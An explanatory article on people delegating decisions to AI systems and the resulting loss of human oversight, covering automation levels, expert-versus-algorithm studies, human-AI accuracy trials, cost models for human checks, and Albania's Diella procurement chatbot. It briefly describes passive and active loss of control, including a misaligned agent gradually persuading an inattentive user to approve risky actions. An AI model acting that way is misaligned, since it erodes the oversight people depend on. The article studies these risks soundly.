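# Voluntary delegation of decisions to AI systems and the loss of human oversight

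## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

Delegating a decision to a machine means giving it the authority to make or carry out a decision that a person would otherwise make. Drivers let a map application choose the route, and trading firms let algorithms buy and sell shares. People usually do this on purpose and for sensible reasons. It concerns AI safety researchers because it can weaken human oversight, which is people's ability to see what a machine is doing, judge it, and stop or reverse it in time. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists the delegation of key decisions to AI under a separate risk category, "loss of human agency and autonomy".

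Delegation involves more than dividing up work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines it as including the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. Someone who uses a calculator, by contrast, hands over only a sum and keeps the decision that depends on it.

### One payment, four arrangements

Suppose a company receives a $12,000 invoice from a supplier it has used before. An accounts clerk compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note, decides whether to pay, and if so makes the transfer.

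Software can act as an adviser in this process. It compares the documents, checks the bank details against those on file, and recommends payment. The clerk still has the papers and may know something that isn't in any file, such as that the last delivery arrived damaged. If the clerk does nothing, no money moves and there is nothing to undo.

The company might then let the software prepare the transfer and send it once the clerk presses a button. This arrangement has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before the machine takes it. No money moves if the clerk does nothing, so the clerk can still stop a payment. But the clerk now looks at a summary the software has assembled, and the damaged delivery will appear there only if someone designed a place for it. The company can change its mind freely until the clerk presses the button, after which it has to ask the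 bank or the supplier for its money back.

With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The machine pays invoices as they come in, and the clerk follows the payments on a list. Inaction now has the opposite result, so if the clerk is at lunch, the company pays. The clerk can stop a payment only by noticing it within whatever delay the designers built in. After that, the clerk can only stop later payments.

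At the far end, nobody watches the software as it makes payments. It records each one in a log, which the clerk or an auditor may read at the end of the month. The company can still switch the whole system off, but that also stops every payment it does owe. Whether it can recover a mistaken payment depends on who received the money and whether they still have it.

How much people can undo depends on the action as well as on the arrangement. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on actions such as sending an email, making a trade or deleting a database than on drafting an email or flagging a database entry. A company could reasonably let software sort its invoices unsupervised and still require approval for every transfer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, likewise treats recommending an action and executing it as different responsibilities.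 Letting a system act directly can change the speed, scope and reversibility of the consequences, and it removes a chance to review the action beforehand.

This matters more with an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps, using tools such as files, browsers and accounts. An agent told to "deal with the invoices" may log in to the bank, write to a supplier and change the supplier's bank details. Each of those is a separate decision, and the company may have thought about only one of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), agents carry heightened risks because they act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm.

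### Levels of automation

Engineers have ranked such arrangements for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's scales back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who described ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined the idea. At level 1 of its scale, the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting. From level 7 to level 9 it acts first and then informs the person automatically (7), on request (8), or only if its program determines that it should (9). At level 10 it decides everything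 and ignores the person. The clerk with a button is at level 5, and the clerk with a list is at level 6 or 7.

Their main refinement was to apply the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. For example, software might read every invoice without help but have no part in choosing which ones to pay. In 2000, Sheridan said he was surprised at how seriously people had taken the published descriptions of the levels. Critics object that a single scale from 1 to 10 assumes that more automation always means less human control.

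In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank an agent's autonomy by the role left to its user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The researchers see a use for observer-level agents where the material is so complex that a user's involvement would add errors. They also treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, since a highly capable agent can be required to ask before every step and a weak one can run unsupervised on a small task. So a machine's skill at a decision does not settle whether anyone should delegate that decision to it.

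Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money by itself once a user gives a simple approval has similar risks to an agent that needs no approval at all. This complicates any such scale, because the two agents sit at different levels even though the approval may make little difference to what happens.

### Formal authority and effective control

Economists studied this problem in companies long before AI agents existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors but often little control over it. The top executives may dominate the board, and may themselves approve what the company's divisions propose with little scrutiny.

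In their model a superior and a subordinate have to choose a project. The superior makes some effort to investigate, and with probability *E* learns what every project is worth. The subordinate does so with probability *e*. A superior who has learned the facts picks her favourite. If she has not, and the subordinate has, she accepts the subordinate's proposal. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect

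*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

where *B* is the value to her of her favourite project and *α*, a number above 0 and up to 1, measures how well the subordinate's favourite serves her. The second term covers the cases in which the subordinate really decides. They occur with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, even though the superior has kept every formal right she had.

Here the clerk is the superior and the software is the subordinate. If the clerk properly examines one invoice in twenty, and the software always has a recommendation, then *E* is 0.05 and *e* is 1, and the software's recommendation decides 95 per cent of the payments. In the model, a superior who knows little does best to accept the proposal, because by choosing for herself she risks picking something worse, so accepting it is not a failure of character. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority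 to subordinates, and both are common reasons for buying such software.

The analogy is limited because the subordinate in the model has interests of his own, such as perks and a career, and an invoice program has none. Its recommendations can still diverge from what the company wants, because other people shaped them. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the theory to AI models that companies buy from vendors, and argues that a system which supplies the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Park tested models on business dilemmas, including Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, in which a vendor adjusts a model toward values such as safety and honesty. After that training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. Commercial models from OpenAI and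 Anthropic were about as rigid or more so, but Park could not compare them with their versions from before alignment training, so that evidence is indirect. A company that follows such recommendations is partly following its vendor's judgment, and better prompts cannot remove limits the vendor has set.

According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), human approval is still real when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. Those conditions can wear away even if the rules stay the same. For example, people who must approve many actions that are nearly always fine can lose attention, which is called approval fatigue.

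### Giving control away without a rebellion

In the invoice example, the company gave away its authority in a few convenient steps, and the software did what its owners had set it to do. This did not require a rebellion, in which a machine pursues its own goal against the people it should serve, although much of the debate about dangerous AI concerns that possibility.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) draws the same distinction. In "active" loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In "passive" loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they trust the systems so strongly that they stop checking. The report adds that researchers have paid most attention to unintended active loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose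 AI* (2026) lists both trust and competitive pressure as reasons for passive loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, for example when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts.

The dangers of delegation and rebellion overlap. A machine that rebelled could do more damage where people had already given it authority, and Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. But the problems of delegation would remain even if no machine ever rebelled.

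One way to keep delegation under control is to insist that it be deliberate. The Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 list of guidelines, include the rule that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) asked the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene about this rule. Greene was unsure what breaking it would look like, since people build the machines and so in some sense delegate everything the machines decide. He took the rule to mean that people should have decided which decisions the machine makes. That is easy for a walking robot, whose owner is happy to let it place its own feet. It is much harder for a machine with an open-ended task, and Greene asked how people can "delegate anything without delegating everything." An employer who tells someone to solve a problem does not add that they mustn't murder anybody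 or spend all the company's money.

### Wiener and Lem

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), had worried about such unstated assumptions decades earlier. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) opens by rejecting a belief Wiener thought common, that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and that people can therefore always interfere and change its course. Wiener allowed that humans may in principle be able to understand any machine they make, but understanding takes time. A machine may finish its task long before anyone grasps how it did so, and criticism of the machine then comes too late to matter.

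Wiener's evidence came from programs that played checkers. They adjusted their strategy based on past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they could beat the people who had programmed them. The programmers had chosen which factors the programs would consider, but they no longer effectively understood many of the steps that led to the moves.

Wiener used a medical example to explain why an off-switch is not enough. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have perfectly good muscles and still be unable to stand, because the body sends back no information about its position. Similarly, people in charge of a fast machine can have the power to stop it without knowing when to use it. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Unsalable bottles bankrupt the owner, who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier. Even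 a slow process with visible results can do this kind of harm if it moves faster than news reaches somebody who can act on it.

The factory also carried out its instructions perfectly. Wiener therefore advised that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started should make sure that its purpose is the one they really want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". Greene's example of the employer suggests that this advice is hard to follow. Wiener also saw that formal mastery guarantees little control, and remarked that clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome must often have controlled what their less intelligent owners did.

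In *Summa Technologiae*, a work of speculation about future technology, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem (1964) considers these questions first for a factory and then for the state. He describes a "black box" that turns the right inputs into the right outputs although nobody, including its designer, knows how. He starts with the management theorist Stafford Beer's plan for a steel mill that regulates itself, with a board of owners above it to make the highest decisions. Lem thought the plan only seemed to leave moral questions to the board, since the mill's "brain" would still lay off workers or cut their pay whenever efficiency required it. The mill could not regulate itself if the brain had to consult a manager about every such choice, but without that consultation it would affect people's lives in ways its makers had not foreseen.

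Under the heading "The Dangers of Electrocracy", Lem then imagines a black box in charge of a whole economy. The box calculates that population growth will lower the standard of living, and decides to put a harmless chemical that reduces fertility into the drinking water. Its program requires it to publish its plans, and a human advisory body applies a "safety brake". Oversight works in this case, but Lem expects few cases to be so clear. Usually the advisers will not know whether to brake, and if they brake too often, the box no longer regulates anything.

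In Lem's next case the box detects that births fall where people use a medicine against tooth decay, and it tries to spread the medicine. It hides nothing and reports the correlation to the advisers, who test the medicine on animals. They find no effect on fertility, because the effect also depends on a second medicine, for hair loss, which animals do not take. Lem insists that the box is no "electronic Satan", since it follows statistical connections and has no information about their causes.

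This is far-fetched as a forecast, and Lem admitted that the example was crude. It is stronger as an argument about oversight, because the harm still happens when the disclosure rule and the expert review both work as planned. Lem's assumption that the box could not answer questions about the consequences of its decisions is now dated, since a language model will offer reasons whenever someone asks. Those reasons may help less than one would hope. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* notes that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and machines.

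Lem was willing to use such machines for particular economic and administrative tasks, and as models for studying society. He thought rule by machine was possible but undesirable, and that the decision itself "should always remain in human hands". Many people who delegate decisions to machines trust humans less than Lem did. Some fear human error, such as an honest official judging wrongly because of tiredness or bias, while others fear that an official with good judgment will be tempted by a bribe.

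## Delegating to avoid human error

Honest and careful people make mistakes, and researchers have counted them for some kinds of decision. Those counts support the strongest argument for taking people out of decisions, which is that machines, and sometimes very simple formulas, make fewer mistakes than experts. The argument also applies to human oversight, because a person who can overrule a more accurate machine may make the results worse.

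### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic version of the argument in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of predicting what someone will do. In clinical prediction, an expert such as a psychiatrist considers the facts of the case and makes a judgment. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule based on past cases turns the facts into a prediction.

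The earliest comparison Meehl found came from the Illinois parole system. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, and counted how many were favourable. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that prison psychiatrists with access to the same facts were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and left many cases undecided.

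Extra information often helped the experts less than one would expect. A 1943 study compared college counsellors' predictions of new students' grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as accurately as the equation did, and men's grades less accurately.

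By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons, and in every one the statistical method did at least as well as the experts. (Meehl scored one study for the experts, but its statistics turned out to be faulty.) In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a larger meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies. They found 136 studies in which people and a mechanical procedure had predicted the same things, from medical diagnoses to bankruptcies. They counted a study for one side only if its advantage was at least about as large as the gap between 50 and 60 per cent correct. The mechanical procedure did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly even. The experts had more information than the procedure in most of the studies, and never less. Professional training and experience made little or no difference. Grove and his colleagues had hoped to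 find areas in which experts do better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common.

American bail judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what they would do if free. The best-known modern study of this kind, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), trained an algorithm to make that prediction. Comparing the algorithm with the judges was difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The study therefore relied on some judges being more lenient than others, although they see similar defendants. It started with the people whom lenient judges had released, and had the algorithm pick which of them to jail until it was as strict as a stricter judge. In one simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people,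 or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime.

None of this history involved a language model. Meehl also limited the claim to questions with a short list of possible answers and machine-readable facts, and he thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. That limit now excludes fewer decisions because, as Recht notes, language models can process the detailed records that doctors keep.

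### Driverless cars

People who ride in robotaxis delegate the driving completely, since nobody is at the wheel. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 per cent lower, or 841 fewer crashes over that distance. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95 per cent lower, or 55 fewer.

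Waymo has to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury to the federal road safety regulator, whoever was at fault. The human figure comes from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, with more weight on the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes on the assumption that 32 per cent are never reported to the police. This assumption favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. For crashes that set off an airbag, where Waymo makes no correction, the reduction is again 82 per cent.

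The comparison has other limits. Waymo is assessing its own product, although it uses public data and methods from peer-reviewed papers. The figures leave out freeways and do not adjust for the time of day. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the data do not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Showing that would require knowing how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, which nobody records. The reduction is also uneven, at 96 per cent for injury crashes at intersections but only 48 per cent for front-to-rear crashes. Human workers still help remotely when a car meets an unusual situation. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

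Even so, human drivers had more than five times as many injury crashes per mile, and these limits seem unlikely to explain a gap that large. On the streets where Waymo operates, someone who wants to avoid injury has good reason to prefer its cars to an average human driver.

### Doctors with and without AI

In medicine, unlike with driverless cars, researchers can test the doctor alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2026 randomised trial, Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians difficult cases to diagnose. Clinicians using conventional resources averaged 75 per cent accuracy. Others worked with a customised version of GPT, which gave its own diagnosis and then summarised where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed. They averaged 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when the clinician did. The AI alone scored 90 per cent.

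The difference between the AI alone and the AI with a clinician was not statistically significant, so the trial does not prove that the clinicians made the AI's results worse, but it gives a hospital little reason to think the clinicians improved them. An earlier trial from 2024, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, had a similar outcome. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and those with a language model scored 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews these trials and another on treatment decisions, in which doctors with GPT-4 did better than doctors without it but not clearly better than GPT-4 alone.

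There are exceptions. In *HeartAgent* (2026), two cardiologists and an AI system each proposed three possible diagnoses for 100 sets of clinical notes. The cardiologists' lists contained the right diagnosis in 65.0 per cent of cases and the system's in 59.7 per cent. When the cardiologists used the system, their figure rose by 12.3 percentage points. The system ran on Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from 2024, and the doctors were better than the system to begin with, which turns out to be important.

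### Why adding a person can lower accuracy

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations.

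This average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

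They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks. In one, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. For every 100 reviews, then, people must have changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In another task, participants identified birds. The AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They knew enough about birds to correct many of the AI's mistakes without rejecting many of its correct answers.

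Experts often object that they can notice something the machine has missed. In Meehl's famous example, a statistical table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but anyone who knows that he has a broken leg this Friday will predict that he stays at home. Meehl accepted that experts can notice such things, but he proposed recording how often they are right when they say that a case is different.

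Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States who receive an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. The researchers compared misconduct among the defendants each judge released with the misconduct expected if the algorithm had released the same share, so that judges would not look worse just for being lenient. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

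The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. But the remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they paid more attention to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. Some judges, then, do notice relevant information that the algorithm lacks. Making every judge follow the algorithm would lose their contribution, but letting every judge override it would, on these figures, lead to more misconduct.

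In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers' own checks of the agents' work were also small. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

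A person helps most by getting right what the machine gets wrong. A mathematical analysis, *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), finds that a combination of the two can outperform both only if each corrects some of the other's errors. In practice the same cases are often hard for both. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's prediction in front of them. The AI was wrong in 120 of these, and the pathologists were a weak check on it, reaching the right diagnosis in only 26 (21.7 per cent). In 93 they gave the same wrong answer as the AI, but in 81 of those they had also been wrong without its help, so they gave up a correct diagnosis in only 12. The AI was still a good adviser, since 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right with its help.

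Some of this weakness may come from how researchers design their experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that in most of them, participants were not told whether their decisions were right. Without that feedback, people can hardly learn when to distrust the AI. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in the studies that provided it. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people also got feedback and with worse results when they did not. An employer who wants a useful human check should therefore let the checkers see how their past decisions turned out.

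### When a human check pays

A check that catches few errors can still be worth having if the errors are expensive. If *p* is the share of payments that the company with the invoice software gets wrong, and *L* is the loss from each wrong payment, then errors cost *pL* per payment on average when there is no check.

Now suppose that a clerk has to approve every payment. The clerk catches a share *c* of the errors, which saves *pcL*. But the clerk also blocks a share *f* of the good payments by mistake, and each of these costs *B* in delays and apologies. Since a share 1 − *p* of the payments are good, this adds (1 − *p*)*fB*. Finally, the clerk's time costs *k* per payment. The check pays if

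*pcL* > (1 − *p*)*fB* + *k*

Suppose a wrong payment costs $10,000 and the clerk catches 13.6 per cent of errors, a low rate that approval fatigue might cause. Each check takes 50 cents' worth of time, and the clerk wrongly blocks 3 per cent of good payments at a cost of $1 each, so checking costs about 53 cents per payment. If the software gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, the check saves $1.36 per payment and is worth doing. If the software improves to one error in 10,000, the check saves less than 14 cents, and the company would do better without it. But if each error at that lower rate cost $1,000,000, the check would save $13.60 per payment and be worth doing again.

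With these numbers and a loss of $10,000, the check costs more than it saves when the software makes fewer than about one error in 2,600 payments. As machines improve, errors become so rare that looking for them costs more than missing them. This is the strongest argument for delegation, because it applies even to a clerk who does some good.

The company can also use the formula to consider options other than keeping or dismissing the clerk. At one error in 10,000, the check saves money on any payment where a mistake would cost more than about $39,000, so the clerk could approve the large payments and leave the small ones to the software. The company could also try to help the clerk catch more errors. At the same error rate and a loss of $10,000, the clerk would be worth keeping if they caught more than 53 per cent of errors. If each wrongly blocked payment cost $100 instead of $1, because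 suppliers charged late fees, the check would cost about $3.50 per payment, which is more than it would save even at one error in 1,000.

### What average accuracy leaves out

All of these sums need a value for *p*, which the company has to estimate from experience, and experience is a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose the software also has a fault that occurs once in a million payments and costs $10 million. The fault adds $10 to the average cost of a payment, ten times as much as ordinary errors of $10,000 at a rate of one in 10,000. Yet a company that had made 100,000 payments would have a 90 per cent chance of never having seen it, and might conclude from its records that it could drop the check. Dropping it would be a mistake if the clerk caught even 13.6 per cent of such faults, because the check would save $1.36 per payment on this fault alone.

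Similarly, Waymo says its cars have driven enough miles to show a large reduction in injuries, but not yet enough to show whether they reduce deaths when deaths are counted separately. The formula also treats losses as independent, but every copy of a program can make the same error at once.

The error rate can also change. Recht points out that statistical rules lose accuracy as the people they describe change, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades after they have stopped working well. If the invoice software went from one error in 10,000 back to one in 1,000, checking would be worthwhile again. But a company that had stopped checking might not find out, since checking was how it measured the error rate. To detect the change, it would need to keep auditing a sample of payments even when checking every payment would be a waste according to the formula.

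A deeper objection concerns what counts as an error. Recht argues that Meehl's contest was "rigged", because the choice of an average score decides the winner in advance. Suppose that 100 prisoners have identical files and that 80 of them would stay out of trouble if released. If the score is the share of correct predictions, and anyone making predictions has only the files to go on, the best policy is to predict success for all 100 and be right 80 times. More generally, let *q* be the share of people with a given file who reoffend, and let *S*(*r*, 1) and *S*(*r*, 0) be the scores for predicting *r* when a person does and does not reoffend. The average score for that group is

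*qS*(*r*, 1) + (1 − *q*)*S*(*r*, 0)

The best prediction therefore depends only on *q* and the scoring rule. Statistical methods estimate *q* by counting past cases. Recht calls this "metrical determinism". It means that whether a machine outperforms experts depends on someone's earlier choice of what to count. This does not show that the experts were right, and a judge's attention to individual detail does not help a defendant who is wrongly jailed.

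Mistakes also go unobserved when a decision-maker is too harsh, according to an article from the Minneapolis Fed, a regional bank in the US central banking system. If a bank refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. A bank that judged its software only by the loans that went bad could make the software look better by refusing more people. Both bail studies avoided this problem by comparing judges and algorithms at equal release rates, but an institution that buys such software may not take the same care.

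In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law largely settles what judges should weigh when setting bail, since they may consider only the risk of misconduct. Elsewhere, decision-makers have more choice. Burgess hoped that counting favourable facts would make parole fairer, less political and more liberal. But a parole board that cared only about preventing new crimes, and gave no weight to the years that harmless men spent in prison, could use the same 21 facts to keep nearly everyone locked up.

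## Delegating to avoid bribery, favouritism and dishonesty

An official who knows which bid for a contract is best can still choose a worse one because its bidder paid a bribe or is a cousin. Better predictions do not solve this problem, since the official has not misjudged the bids. Such dishonesty gives people a second reason to delegate decisions to AI systems. An AI system has no relatives to favour, debts to pay or ambitions to further, so a briber has nothing to offer it.

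The argument applies especially well to public procurement. Governments usually buy things through tenders, in which they announce a contract, invite companies to bid, and pick a winner. The officials who pick the winner are attractive targets for bribery, because a contract may be worth far more than they earn in a lifetime.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and put it in charge of public procurement. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported Rama's claim that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. According to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, Rama promised that public tenders would be "100% free of corruption". He later called Albania "a country of cousins" in which total fairness is difficult, according to a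 New York Times article relayed by the Kosovo newspaper Koha.

Diella could do much less than this suggests. AKSHI, the state agency that runs Albania's digital services, had launched it in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website. Anliker reports in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung that AKSHI developed it with Microsoft. The first version answered citizens' questions and guided them through online services, and a few months later it gained a talking avatar in traditional dress. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump, points out that Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, and treats the appointment as symbolic. After the appointment, the IT expert Besmir Semanaj told the German broadcaster DW that Diella was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system", and that the public did not know what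 data it relied on or who was responsible for maintaining it.

Diella's work on tenders was still a plan in August 2026, when IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that the system would eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate bids. The government had said that Diella's decisions would be auditable, but it had not fully explained how the system would oversee tenders. Decisions could be auditable whether an official must approve each recommendation, can veto it, or only reads a log afterwards.

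Diella therefore cannot show whether software awards contracts more honestly than people do. It is more useful as evidence about who would control such software.

### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, SPAK, took action against an alleged criminal network at the top of AKSHI. Tirana Times (2025) reported measures against eight people, including AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and deputy director, Hava Delibashi, who were both placed under house arrest. Prosecutors suspected them of belonging to a group that systematically manipulated public procurement.

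The accusations have since become more detailed. According to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026), SPAK has investigated 19 AKSHI tenders with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. Prosecutors allege that the group chose the winners in advance, inflated the value of contracts, and used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their complaints. According to IntelliNews' summary of a 2026 investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), prosecutors also accuse senior officials of taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

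These are allegations, and the courts have so far ruled only on preliminary matters. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged Karçanaj and Delibashi with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. They had also charged two technology company owners, but OCCRP reported that they had not yet indicted any of the accused. A special court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, and an appeals court later overturned part of what the prosecutors had asked for. Police arrested the last fugitive in the case, the businessman Ergys Agasi, on 26 August. In early November Karçanaj was still under investigation. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reported that Albania's highest court had granted a defence appeal and replaced her house arrest with a ban on leaving the country and a duty to report to the police twice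 a month.

OCCRP found that the suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development. The accusations concern people who ran the agency behind the software, not anything the software did.

Rama has continued to defend the project. In January 2026, a few weeks after the house arrests, he said of the country of cousins that "now we have a completely different picture". In September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to *Rama* (2026), a report of the speech in the Kosovo newspaper Zëri.

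### Who is worth bribing afterwards

Even if every accusation against AKSHI's leaders proved false, the case would point to a weakness in the argument. A machine doesn't take bribes, but the people who decide what it does may still be influenced by family ties or debts.

Suppose a government awards 100 contracts a year, each decided by a different official, and companies would pay a €10,000 bribe to win any one of them. Each official could sell one favour for €10,000, whereas someone who controlled a single scoring rule for all 100 contracts could sell favours worth up to €1,000,000 a year.

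Penalties that deterred the officials may not deter this person. Suppose getting caught costs an official the equivalent of €500,000 in fines, prison and lost income, and that investigators catch one bribe-taker in 20. The expected cost of taking a bribe is then €25,000, so an official who thinks only about money would turn down €10,000 but accept €1,000,000. The official would accept the larger bribe even if getting caught were certain, unless the state also confiscated the money.

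Large-scale corruption also becomes easier to keep secret. A company that wanted to rig all 100 contracts once had to approach 100 people. If each had a 2 per cent chance of reporting the offer, there was only a 13 per cent chance that none of them would. If the company has to approach only one person, that chance is 98 per cent.

The €1,000,000 figure is an upper limit, because a rule that made the same company win every time would attract attention. One rule is also easier to guard than 100 officials, because a government that can't afford an independent expert in each of 100 offices can still hire several to examine one formula. So centralising the decision could reduce or increase corruption, depending on how well the government protects the rule.

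Favouritism can enter the rule at several points, starting with the criteria. Suppose one company scores 90 out of 100 on price and 60 on experience, and its rival scores 70 and 90. If price counts for 70 per cent of the total and experience for 30, the first company wins by 81 points to 76. If each counts for half, the rival wins by 80 to 75. Both weightings sound reasonable, and the software would apply either correctly. An official who knew the likely bidders could therefore choose weights that made a particular company win. In the AKSHI case, Vox News, an Albanian news site, reports that investigators accuse Karçanaj in their file of setting unlawful criteria that favoured certain companies.

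Falsifying data can work just as well for a cheat. If the software takes past performance into account, a clerk could record a late delivery that never happened against a rival's name. The software would then choose the wrong winner without making any error in its calculation. People who maintain the system could also change a weight in an update shortly before a large tender and change it back afterwards. This is one reason it matters that Semanaj could not find out who maintains Diella.

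Someone also decides which contracts go through the system. An official who can switch the software off by claiming an emergency, or declare a tender secret, can bypass it for the contracts they want to rig. AKSHI already handles some of its tenders as state secrets.

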